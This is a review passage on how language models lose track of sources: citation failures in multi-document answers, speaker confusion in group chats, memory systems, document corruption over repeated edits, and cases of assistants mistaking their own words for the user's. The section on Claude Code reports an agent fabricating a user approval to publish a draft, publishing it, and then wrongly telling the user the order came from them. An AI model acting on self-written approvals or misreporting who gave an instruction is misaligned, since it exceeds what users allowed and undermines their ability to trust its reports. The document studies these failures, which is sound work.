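The agents also damaged the records. Each step left between 84% and 94% of the records fully intact. If failures at different steps were independent, only about 60% would remain intact after all five. A program could prevent most of this damage by storing the source and letting the agents handle only the text.

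Such records would also make checking easier. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents' logs often list what an agent did without showing which source supports which claim, and calls for linking every key claim to its evidence. The tracing experiment supports this argument, because Hirsch and colleagues had to write separate software for each of the three systems just to find out what each agent had read and written.

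## Losing the source in long documents and group conversations

A research agent can lose a source when text passes from one part of the system to another. A single model can also lose track of a source in its own context window. Someone might give an assistant twenty documents, or a month of messages from a group chat, and get a correct answer credited to the wrong document or person.

### When the answer is right but the evidence is not

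*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) defines a citation failure as a valid answer whose cited documents do not fully support it. It calls an invalid answer a response failure, which no choice of citations could fix.

Their example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One supplied document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that answers "28 March 2004" should cite both, because a reader who doesn't know the capital can't confirm the date from the second alone. Omitting the first is a citation failure, while answering "1960" is a response failure.

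Earlier tests scored the citations for right and wrong answers together, so a model's wrong answers could lower its citation score. Buchmann and Gurevych used questions with known answers and known evidence, each with about 20 documents. They calculated the share of necessary documents that a model cited for the questions it answered correctly. Citation recall counts claims instead of documents. On questions that need a chain of two to four documents, Qwen3-32B cited 62.5% of the necessary documents overall, but 76.1% when its answer was correct.

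The table gives the share of necessary documents cited with correct answers, for six of the 18 models.

| Model | One document, answer in its words | One document, yes or no answer | Chain of two to four documents | Two-step chains and time spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.6% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6% | 100% | 74.2% | 91.1% |
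| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4% | 44.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% |

Citing a single document is nearly a solved problem for all but the smallest models, even when the answer is "yes" and that word appears nowhere in the document. Models do worse when an answer depends on several documents. They usually cite the one that contains the answer but miss those needed for the earlier steps in the reasoning. They also tend to cite too few documents.

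Buchmann and Gurevych count a missing citation as a failure even if the model learned the fact in training, because the reader still needs the evidence. On the chain questions, models cited better when the relevant information had been in their training data, although the researchers had expected such prior knowledge to make citations worse.

Because wrong answers are set aside, each model is scored on a different set of questions. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, answered only 1.1% of the chain questions correctly, but on those it cited 50.0% of the necessary documents, slightly more than Llama 3.3 70B did on a far larger set. The scores are therefore better for comparing types of question than for ranking models.

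To reduce citation failure, Buchmann and Gurevych combined three scores for each document: the probability the model assigned to citing it, the model's attention (internal weights that govern how much it draws on each earlier token) and a search program's estimate of relevance. Attention was good at finding the document that contained the answer. The search program, which also used the question, was better at finding the earlier links. The combined score beat the model's own citations for all six open models on all six datasets, with one exception, and the average relative gain was at least 5%.

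The combined method always selects a preset number of documents, which alone keeps it from citing too few. In ordinary use, someone would have to decide how many documents each claim needs. Outsiders also can't read the attention weights of most commercial models.

### From one document to several

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, tested whether models find even the right page. They asked 20 models 1,897 questions about PDFs averaging 41 pages. The models had to answer each question and mark the paragraph, table or figure that supported their answer.

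One question asked for the hourly rates in a contract's five optional one-year extensions. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, starting with $170 for the technical lead, but marked a different price table as its source, where the corresponding figure was $145. Anyone who checked the citation would have concluded that the answer was wrong.

In the next table, the first three columns of figures show the percentage of pages containing crucial evidence that were cited by the model. The last column shows the percentage of all questions for which the model gave both a correct answer and adequate evidence.

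| Model | One document | Several documents, evidence in one | Several documents, evidence in more than one | Answer and evidence both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 91.5% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.8% | 94.3% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.5% | 79.9% | 75.4% | 59.0% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 69.7% | 59.5% | 56.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.4% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 22.5% |
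| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.6% | 6.2% | 12.2% | 11.1% |

Extra documents hurt some models but not others. Both Gemini models found a slightly larger share of the right pages when irrelevant documents were added to the relevant one. They did worse when the evidence was spread across documents, which fits the results for chain questions. GPT-5.4 lost almost nine points from the irrelevant documents alone, and the small Qwen model hardly ever found the right page when they were present.

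But the three groups contain different questions, and some may be harder. For a fairer comparison, Ma and colleagues took the questions with evidence in one document and removed all the other documents. The average mark for answers rose from 53 to 67 out of 100 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 73 to 82 for Qwen3.5-27B, so irrelevant documents do make these models' answers worse. The researchers tried this with only four open models and report marks only for answers, so it is unclear how much the citations improved.

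The quality of a model's answers is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. GPT-5.4 had an average mark of 87 for its answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus each had 86, but Qwen3.6-Plus got both the answer and the evidence right on only 17.5% of the questions.

Ma and colleagues found that imprecise boxes caused only 1 to 5% of the failures, so the test measures more than how well a model can draw a box on a page. Image quality matters more. When they halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its average mark fell from 72 to 67, but the share of questions with both parts right fell from 22.5% to 11.8%. The Gemini models received the original PDF files, while most of the open models received reduced images, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the gap between them.

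### One fact, several sources

Several articles usually cover the same news event, and a sentence in a summary may draw on all of them. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes CAMS, a system that keeps track of these sources by working with claims instead of passages. A language model extracts short claims from each article and copies a supporting quote for each claim, and ordinary software then finds where the quote occurs. The system merges claims from different articles if each implies the other, whereas a program that measured only similarity could easily merge "30 killed" with "47 killed". The merged claim keeps the locations of all its quotes. When the model writes the summary, it has to end each sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used.

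Guan tested CAMS on 450 statements from human-written summaries, each with known support in at least two articles. CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources, compared with 38% for Attribute First, a 2024 method that selects passages before writing. Its citations were also correct more often (75% against 61%). A crude control that always added a second article found 57% of the sources, but only 55% of its citations were correct, so CAMS did not get its result just by citing more. Without its merging step, CAMS found 31% of the sources, fewer than Attribute First.

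CAMS did not write these 450 statements, so the 64% may not carry over to its own summaries. For those, Guan reports a citation precision of 84%, compared with 76% for Attribute First and 59% for a model that wrote the summary and citations together. Human checkers needed 9 seconds per claim with CAMS and 31 with that model, mostly because CAMS pointed them to a short quote instead of a whole passage. Running CAMS costs about eight times as much, which may be worth paying for a legal or medical summary but hardly for a quick overview of the news.

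Keeping claims separate also helps when sources disagree. On a set of news stories with conflicting reports, CAMS presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for Attribute First. If sources report different death tolls and a summary gives only one, the reader won't know that another source disagreed.

### Who said what in a group chat

Suppose some parents are planning a school trip in a group chat. Marta suggests the science museum on 4 June. Daniel, whom the others call Danny, prefers the zoo. Ruth, the teacher in charge, settles on the museum and later moves the trip to 11 June.

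An assistant could make four mistakes here. It could credit Daniel with Marta's suggestion, count Daniel and Danny as two people, report that Marta chose the museum when the decision was Ruth's, or give the date as 4 June. Only the first is a plain misattribution, but the others also come from losing track of who said something, in what capacity, or whether it still holds.

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a test by Tencent and Fudan University, sorts errors about group chats and meeting transcripts into these same four types. Confused roles were the most common, and misidentified speakers were also frequent. Unrecognised aliases and outdated information were less common. In one case, three people answered questions in a shared work channel. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the person who created the channel and wrote its rules for the senior member. It treated the person who made the final decisions as a subordinate,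 and then got the whole chain of reporting wrong.

The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 30% of the tasks of this kind, and the weakest, MiniMax M2.5, solved 10%. The scores are low partly because an answer had to meet every one of its criteria, about 13 on average. Across the whole test, which also covers personal notes, fitness logs and similar material, GPT-5.4 solved 19% of the tasks but met at least 60% of the criteria on about 77% of the tasks. Only 45 tasks involved group chats and meetings, so the four errors might rank differently in a larger set.

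### Storing the speaker with each statement

When a conversation is too long for the context window, an assistant needs a separate memory. If that memory stores Daniel's preference as "prefers the zoo" without his name, no later search can recover whose preference it was.

*SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that stores every message word for word with its speaker, time and channel. A language model also writes short records about people and the group. Each record names the person who supplied the information and the person it concerns. If Alice believes that Bob has agreed, the record lists Alice as the source and Bob as the subject. When information changes, the system adds a new record linked to the old one, which helps with outdated information.

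The researchers ran three tests with questions about group conversations, using two language models. They compared the memory system with alternatives that included two other memory systems, A-MEM and HippoRAG, and an ordinary keyword search.

| Test | Language model | SpeakerMem-R1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.9% | 44.6% (keyword search) |
| SocialMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.2% | 56.8% (A-MEM) |
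| EverMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.9% | 52.5% (keyword search) |
| GroupMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 42.7% | 46.2% (keyword search) |
| SocialMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 64.4% | 61.3% (HippoRAG) |
| EverMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 60.0% | 57.6% (HippoRAG) |

With DeepSeek, the system scored 3.3, 12.4 and 9.4 percentage points higher than the best rival. The 12.4-point gain, on SocialMemBench, came from a version without one of the search steps. With that step, the gain was 8.1 points. With GPT-5.6-luna, the gains shrank to two or three points, and keyword search scored higher than the system on GroupMemBench.

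These figures also don't isolate the effect of storing the speaker. SpeakerMem-R1 differs in several ways from the systems it was compared with, and the researchers let those systems keep speaker names too where their software allowed it. Removing either the original messages or the written records lowered accuracy on all three tests. A direct test would run the same system with and without the speaker names.

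On SocialMemBench, whose conversations fit into the context window, giving the model the entire conversation worked as well or better, scoring 69.4% with DeepSeek and 71.3% with GPT-5.6-luna. In a separate comparison on EverMemBench, SpeakerMem-R1 had the best overall score but correctly answered only 44% of the questions about roles, compared with 53% for the best rival.

### Why facts can survive when their sources do not

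Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested whether models gradually forget the beginning of a long conversation and found no such decline, so length may not explain all of these failures. They gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts at the start of a conversation, such as a project's codename. Every later message from the user contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. At each turn the model had to summarise the conversation or answer a question that depended on the facts.

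GPT-4o still had all 12 right after 142 turns, when the researchers stopped, and DeepSeek had all 12 right after 200. When the user tried to change the codename from AlphaStarFish to BetaFish, GPT-4o pointed out the original instruction and asked for clarification.

This is good evidence that a long conversation does not inevitably make a model lose facts. But GPT-4o often restated the facts word for word in its answers, so it usually had a recent copy to work from, which may have mattered a good deal. Two hundred messages averaging 600 words come to 120,000 words, or roughly 160,000 tokens, and Ma and Liu only assumed that DeepSeek's context window was large enough. If it wasn't, the model must have relied on its own summaries for the facts.

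Ma and Liu describe their test as mostly simple retrieval, and they mention an experiment by Du and colleagues in which models reasoned worse as the input got longer. Adding irrelevant material lowered accuracy by 14% to 85%, even though the models could still find all the evidence.

The codename test also didn't require attribution. All 12 facts came from the same opening message, so a model could repeat "AlphaStarFish" without tracking who said it. In the parents' chat, a search for "museum" would turn up messages from Marta and Ruth, and possibly Daniel's objection. To say who made the decision, a model has to match the right statement to its sender and know what authority that person had. It can therefore remember that the trip is to the museum and still wrongly credit the decision to Marta.

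Sethu, Holden and colleagues (2026), in *VoxMem*, used spoken conversations to measure memory for what people said separately from memory for who said it. They asked 15 models the same 799 questions, with histories ranging from two and a half to 20 minutes of audio. Each longer history contained everything in the shorter one, so the questions and their evidence stayed the same. In one example, two people have each talked to the assistant about replacing a lamp. One of them later asks what they themselves had said, and the model has to recognise the voice to choose the right conversation.

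When the history grew from two and a half minutes to about ten, the five commercial models' average accuracy fell from 64.5% to 55.6% on questions about what people had said, and from 43.0% to 32.7% on questions about who had said it. Across all 15 models, accuracy after 20 minutes was 70% of its starting level for what people said and 67% for who said it. The models were thus much worse at remembering speakers from the start, but their accuracy on speakers declined only slightly faster.

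In VoxMem, unlike in Ma and Liu's test, memory for plain facts got worse as the history grew. The most likely reason is that longer histories contain more conversations on the same topic with different details, which are easy to confuse, whereas there was little to confuse with the codename. But longer histories also contain more unrelated talk, so the test can't separate the effect of similar conversations from the effect of length. *CL-bench Life* doesn't resolve this either, because although GPT-5.4 did best there on the longest inputs, nearly all of those were activity logs, not conversations.

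In VoxMem, 48% of the models' errors about speakers were failures to connect a voice with the right statement. Models also named the wrong speakers in *CL-bench Life*, even though written chats should be easier because they show a name beside every message.

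## Assistants that mistake their own words for the user's

An assistant can credit a statement to the wrong speaker even when talking to only one person, because the context window also contains the assistant's own words. In January 2026, an AI agent wrote itself an order to publish an unfinished article, published it, and then told the article's author that the order had come from them.

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to open a preview of a draft and list its five worst typos or errors. Claude listed five real ones, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy" and put the uncorrected draft online. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied "Ha, no that was your message!", then fixed the typos and published the draft again.

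In a second, harmless case, Claude had only partly finished a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, giving thanks, remarking on the price of flights from Amsterdam to Johannesburg and promising to check the Paris route by hand.

These are misattributions because the words are in the conversation but the model assigns them to the wrong speaker. Dwyer had switched off Claude Code's permission requests, so Claude could act on the order and publish the draft without his approval. Some readers thought switching them off was the real mistake. A permission request would probably have kept the draft offline, but the misattributed order would still have been in the conversation for Claude to act on later.

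### A wrong label or a wrong reading

Two different errors could explain why Claude attributed its own order to deploy to the user. The harness may have stored Claude's text under the user's role marker, in which case Claude correctly read a mislabelled conversation. Or the harness may have labelled the text as the assistant's, and Claude treated it as the user's anyway.

In *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026), Dwyer first suggested that the harness was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user, which would explain why Claude was so sure of itself. Dwyer was less certain in an update to the article, after readers had reported similar mix-ups with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and several had doubted that the harness was at fault. If products with separately built software show the same problem, a bug in Claude Code can't be the whole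 cause.

The wording of the messages also counts against Dwyer's first theory, because a model's reasoning seldom contains "please deploy" or a promise to look something up by hand. Claude seems to have written what a user would write, which language models are able to do. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes experiments in which chat models write the user's next message when researchers put the user's role marker after the assistant's answer. In normal use, the model ends its message with a special token and the harness waits for the person.

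*Edward James Young's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, reported in April 2026 that Claude Code sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" while monitoring training runs unattended. Some of these messages told it to monitor differently, and it did. If the harness had simply mislabelled the model's reasoning, the text would not have needed to include "Human:", so the model probably wrote the user's side of the conversation itself.

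The harness may still have contributed to the confusion. In one set of Claude Code logs, sg4tech's *Claude user role is not human* (2026) found that 86.7% of the entries with the user role were probably not typed by a person. Most of these were tool results and templates inserted by the software. In this harness, the user role is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the entry.

An excerpt that another user posted in Young's thread shows how this might lead to a false approval. Claude asked whether to commit some changes (save them to the project's history). An automatic notice that a background agent had finished came next, followed by a message that began "Yes, please commit". The notice appeared where the user's answer would normally have been, and the model may have written the answer itself. When the user objected, Claude agreed that the message wasn't the user's and disregarded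 it, whereas Dwyer got a denial. Neither reply is good evidence about the labels, because a model can produce either without using them.

Anthropic does not appear to have published an explanation. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, traces users' complaints to three other changes. One was a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but it began on 26 March, two months after Dwyer's case.

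The closest thing to a reply is one line in Anthropic's July release notes for Claude Code. Notifications from background tasks now include a statement that no human input has occurred, which is meant to stop Claude from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". Anthropic evidently knew of approvals that nobody had given and connected them with notifications. But the fix doesn't settle the argument, because it changes the harness but works by giving the model clearer text to read.

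The exact tokens Claude received in Dwyer's session would settle the cause in that case, because they would show which marker preceded "Those are all intentional". The published screenshots show only what the harness displayed. Whatever the cause, the harness has a record of what the person typed, so it could block publishing until the person types an approval.

### How often this happens

These reports can't show how common the mistake is, because nobody has counted the sessions in which Claude attributed everything correctly. People have little reason to post a screenshot unless something went wrong, and Dwyer suspects that they notice the mistake only when Claude gives itself permission to do something bad. The user in one widely shared Reddit thread noticed because Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too", an order to shut down an expensive machine. Users might not notice if Claude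 wrote "yes, that looks fine" and attributed it to them.

Dwyer saw the problem a few times in one day and then not for months. Anthropic could have introduced a fault, removed it and introduced it again, or a rare error could have clustered by chance. Dwyer also passes on the impression that the problem occurs when a conversation nears the limit of the context window. But long sessions contain more messages, so they have more chances for an error. Showing that length matters would require comparing the error rate per message in long and short sessions.

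### The same text in three roles

A direct test of the model explanation is to give a model correct labels and see whether it can tell which messages are its own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 25 open-weight models, whose internal states anyone can inspect. The researchers wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions and placed each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. They used each model's own chat format, so only the role marker and any accompanying formatting changed. The models had not written the descriptions, but a model in a real conversation also has little besides the labels to identify its own messages.

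A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer holds a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers measured the distance d between these lists for the three versions of a text. Changing the marker always shifts the numbers a little, so they asked whether the assistant version stood apart from the other two:

R(assistant) = d(user, system) / average of d(assistant, user) and d(assistant, system)

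Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart, and the assistant version is 10 units from each. Then R(assistant) is 2/10, or 0.2. R(user) is 10 divided by the average of 10 and 2, or 1.67, and R(system) is the same. The assistant version has the smallest ratio, so it is the odd one out. A layer passes if the assistant version is the odd one out for at least 80% of the 75 texts set aside for testing. A model has the internal mark, which Li and colleagues call a "self-index", if any layer beyond the first third of the network passes.

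Thirteen of the 25 models carried the mark. In Qwen3.8-27B it was present at all 64 layers.

The researchers then asked each model who had written the message, with the options "you", "the user" and "the system". They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the other kinds. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" for 77% of its own messages and at most 7% of the others. Seven models met the criterion, and all seven carried the mark. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the chance of all seven falling among the 13 marked models would be

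C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n.

The mark also affected the models when nobody asked them a question. Li and colleagues compared the models' next-token predictions across the three versions of a text. The last column below shows how much the predictions differed between the assistant version and the other two, relative to how much they differed between the user and system versions.

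| Group | Number of models | Relative change in predictions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark and recognition | 7 | 5.1 |
| Mark only | 6 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 12 | 0.46 |

In the 12 models with neither, moving a text from the user to the system changed the predictions more than making it the model's own.

Eighteen of the 25 models failed to recognise their own messages in conversations of two or three messages, even though the messages were correctly labelled. This weakens Dwyer's inference from Claude's confidence, because a model can deny its own words even when the harness works correctly. But Claude was not among the models tested, and failing to identify who wrote a message is a different error from writing an order in the user's name.

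A more capable model is not necessarily better at this. Among the 16 models with published scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, the scores showed no relation to the mark or to recognition. Qwen3.8-27B carries the mark, but Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which have the same architecture, don't. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark arises when developers train a model as an agent, because an agent does better if it keeps its own records separate from everything else it reads. They suggest comparing a model before and after such training, which nobody seems to have done.

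### Removing and adding the mark

Thorough training might produce both the mark and recognition without one depending on the other. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the mark inside a model while it was reading. They tested six models, one of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of seven set-ups.

At each layer they found the eight directions along which an assistant message differs most from the same text as a user message. A direction here is a particular pattern of change in the layer's numbers. They fitted these directions on half of the texts and tested them on the other half, with two edits:

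1. To remove the mark, they took an assistant message and replaced its values along the eight directions with those of the same text as a user message.
2. To install the mark, they gave a user message the values of the assistant version.

After removal, the models answered "you" for at most 7% of their own messages in all seven set-ups. Installation made the models in every set-up claim some user messages as their own. On a scale where 100% means that a model claims the edited user messages as often as its own messages, the results ranged from 9% to 126%. Editing 64 directions per layer instead of eight raised the results to between 21% and 166%.

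The edits support a causal claim because the answer changed while the model, the text and the role marker stayed the same. The researchers also checked that the edits had not simply damaged the models. The edited models were still right at least 93% of the time when asked for the last number in the message or for an unrelated multiplication. Editing eight random directions instead changed the rate of "you" answers by at most 15 percentage points. Removing the mark worked in every case, so these models need it to recognise their own messages. Installing it worked less well, which suggests that the mark isn't always enough, and six models carried it without recognising their own messages.

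Another test is closer to Dwyer's case, because the model has to act on a message without being asked who wrote it. In one message of a number-guessing game, the writer says they have chosen the secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" if it wrote the message and guess if the user did. In five of the seven set-ups, the model played well enough for the researchers to test the edits. Removing the mark made models more likely to act as the guesser, or installing it made them more likely to act as the chooser, and no edit had the opposite effect. In the other two set-ups, the model recognised its own messages when asked but couldn't keep the roles apart in the game.

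The results also depend on small formatting details. Qwen's chat format adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier messages. When the researchers left it out, Qwen3.8-27B without written reasoning recognised only 10% of its own messages, down from 79%. The mark remained at only nine early layers, too early to count under the researchers' definition. With written reasoning, the model still recognised 63%. This makes the two explanations of Dwyer's case harder to separate, because a harness can label every message correctly and still make a model fail to recognise its own words by formatting them slightly differently.

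Each text in these tests was only 49 to 65 tokens long, and in the main version it opened the conversation, where an assistant message is unusual. The researchers repeated the test on 17 models with the text as a reply to a user's request. Again, no model recognised its own messages without the mark, but some models changed groups. Gemma-4-31B, for example, recognised its marked messages only in this version. Nobody has run the test on a session like Dwyer's, with hours of tool results and notifications between the messages.

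### Misread words and a delay

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, July 2026) came closer to testing memory. Psychologists use "reality monitoring" to mean telling what one has perceived from what one has imagined. The researchers adapted a human test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some rounds the model received two words and had to copy the second, and in others it received one word and added a second of its own. It then had to classify the second word as external or internal.

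When asked immediately, the models identified all of their own words correctly. They made more mistakes with the supplied words, often because they had misread them. Suppose a model receives "bed, pillow" and copies it as "bed, dream". If it then classifies "dream" as its own word, the answer is scored as wrong, although the model did come up with "dream". Failure to copy the word was the strongest predictor of these apparent source errors. When Gemma 3 12B did the whole task in one message, it miscopied 63% of the supplied words but gave the right source for all 53 it copied correctly.

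Even without a delay, misreading does not explain all the errors. When the researchers spread the same steps over several messages, Gemma 3 12B miscopied only 10% of the supplied words, but its judgments about the words it copied correctly were right 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions about the words' sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of about 76% of the supplied words and 38% of their own. They credited the other 62% or so of their own words to an outside source, the same direction of error as in Dwyer's case. Excluding the miscopied words raised accuracy on the supplied ones only to 79%, so misreading was no longer the main problem.

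Most of the models had apparently not kept track of the source and tended to answer "external" regardless. A model that always gave that answer would identify every supplied word correctly but mislabel all of its own. Only Llama 3.3 70B could usually tell the two apart. After the delay, the models' confidence ratings had almost no relation to whether their answers were correct.

However, the delay may not have tested what it seems to, because the researchers left the context length at the default setting of Ollama, the program that ran the models, and that default can be short. If the longer conversations exceeded it, the early word pairs would have dropped out and the models could only have guessed. The models also belong to older families than most of those in Li and colleagues' test. A useful next step would be to give newer models the same word pairs, with a context window that certainly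 holds the whole conversation.

### Bensen's "trace mutation"

A researcher running the word-pair test knows where each word came from, but in a long working session the assistant and the user constantly rephrase each other, and the record of who decided what can change without anyone noticing. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) calls this "trace mutation" and describes two forms. The model may restate what the user said with a different meaning, or it may lose track of what it contributed to earlier work. The evidence is one example of each, both from Bensen's own sessions and analysed only by Bensen, so trace mutation is still a hypothesis.

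In the first example, a user in a frustrating programming session wrote that in some better future "we will build back into the framework and unify it", but that today the priority was to escape an endless loop of problems. The model agreed and offered a plan with no "later we'll unify". Bensen thinks the model turned a promise to unify the code later into a ban on doing so.

That may be right, but the phrase appears in a list of things the plan leaves out, so it could also mean that unification is not part of today's work, as the user wanted. How the model treated unification later in the session would be better evidence than the wording of one reply.

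Bensen also showed the exchange to models from ten families, in 40 sessions, and none identified the reversal without help. This could mean that the error is hard for models to detect, or that they interpreted the reply differently from Bensen. The sessions can't show which, because the answers were graded against Bensen's own interpretation and the prompts changed during the study. One check would be to ask several people who haven't seen Bensen's analysis to read the exchange and say what the reply meant.

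In the second example, a user and a model had written a document together. The user asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology, and the model answered "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section". Bensen argues that the model dropped its share of the responsibility just when blame came up. The reply is a milder version of "that was your message", since the user had written part of the document. But a single pronoun is weak evidence, and the model may only have been echoing the user's suggestion.

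Bensen's practical warning is more convincing than the theory. When a session becomes confused, people often ask for a summary and start a new session with it. If the summary contains the altered version of the user's words, the new session begins with that version as an agreed fact, and the model no longer has the original words to check it against.

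## Changing the meaning of a text or a speaker's claim

A language model can reverse a user's instruction in conversation or lose a citation as text passes between agents. It can also damage a document when asked only to rearrange it, or summarise a cautious finding as a general rule. People easily miss these changes because they often delegate this work to avoid reading the text themselves.

### Making a change and undoing it

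Checking an edit normally requires knowing what the finished document should look like. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this requirement with a test called DELEGATE-52, in which the model carries out one instruction and then a second that reverses the change. A perfect editor would return the original document, so a program only has to compare the first version with the last.

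One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model is first told to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, then to merge the files into one ledger in date order. Each instruction starts a new session, so the model can't look back at the original when it merges the files. If it dropped a payment or altered an amount during the split, the mistake will normally remain after the merge. The merged ledger then goes through another pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back, until it has been through ten pairs, or 20 edits.

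The test covers 52 kinds of document, from Python programs and recipes to crystallography files and music notation. Most are between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long. The model also receives related material that it doesn't need, such as Hack Club's expense policy. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each kind of document. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

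The table gives each model's average score out of 100. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
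| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 69% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| o3 | 85.2 | 58.1 | 48.2 | 79% |
| o1 | 86.4 | 57.6 | 48.1 | 78% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.3 | 56.4 | 46.8 | 78% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3 | 55.2 | 45.1 | 77% |
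| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 81% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.1 | 25.0 | 19.2 | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 97% |

Over 20 edits, the three best models lost an average of 25 points, and all 19 models lost an average of 50. Laban and colleagues describe the 25-point loss as 25% of the content, but a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong. For example, a recipe that lost all its tips and nothing else would score 80.

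Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 points, the researchers' threshold for trusting a model with the work, in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did much better on Python, where 17 of the 19 preserved the programs without loss. This is probably largely because developers can train models on programming tasks that a computer checks automatically.

### A few large failures

A score of 96.8 after two edits sounds safe. But if every round trip preserved 96.8% of what was left, ten of them would preserve

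0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

or 72%. Gemini 3.1 Pro actually scored 80.9 after 20 edits, so its losses accumulated more slowly than that. One likely reason is that most documents came with fewer than ten pairs of tasks, so the researchers had to repeat some, and a task that has already done its damage may do less the second time.

Individual documents degraded less steadily than this. In 62% of Gemini's runs, no round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more. Drops of that size in the other 38% account for 86% of its total loss, or about 16 of the 19 points. The documents in those runs must therefore have lost more than 40 points to such drops on average, so several good edits in a row are little assurance that the next one will be good.

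The strongest models also made errors that are harder to notice. Weaker models' errors were mostly deletions, while the strongest models' errors were mostly in content they kept, so checking for missing content would not reveal them.

Scores were lower on longer documents, and the gap grew with the number of edits. After two edits, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of 10,000. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 and 59.9. Removing the irrelevant material raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 after 20. Most of these differences would not have shown up in a short test, and GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 would have looked equal, although they ended 16 points apart.

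Laban and colleagues found that letting four GPT models read files, write files and run code lowered their scores after 20 edits by six points on average. A program can move a line without retyping it, but the tasks required understanding the text, so a short program could seldom complete them, and the models often rewrote the files themselves. GPT-5.4 edited with code alone in 45% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 10%.

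The round-trip test can't show whether the split or the merge did the damage, and half of its edits are reversals that a user would seldom request. If both halves did equal damage, Gemini would lose about 1.6 points on its first one-way edit instead of 3.2. The test also favours the models, because a half-finished change is easier to undo, and a model judge found that they carried out about one instruction in six only partly. Finally, the test leaves out edits with no exact reverse, such as improving the style, where a change of meaning would be harder to define and may be more likely.

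Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and argued that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. That is plausible, because the experiment used a simple harness, but Microsoft gives no scores for a better one.

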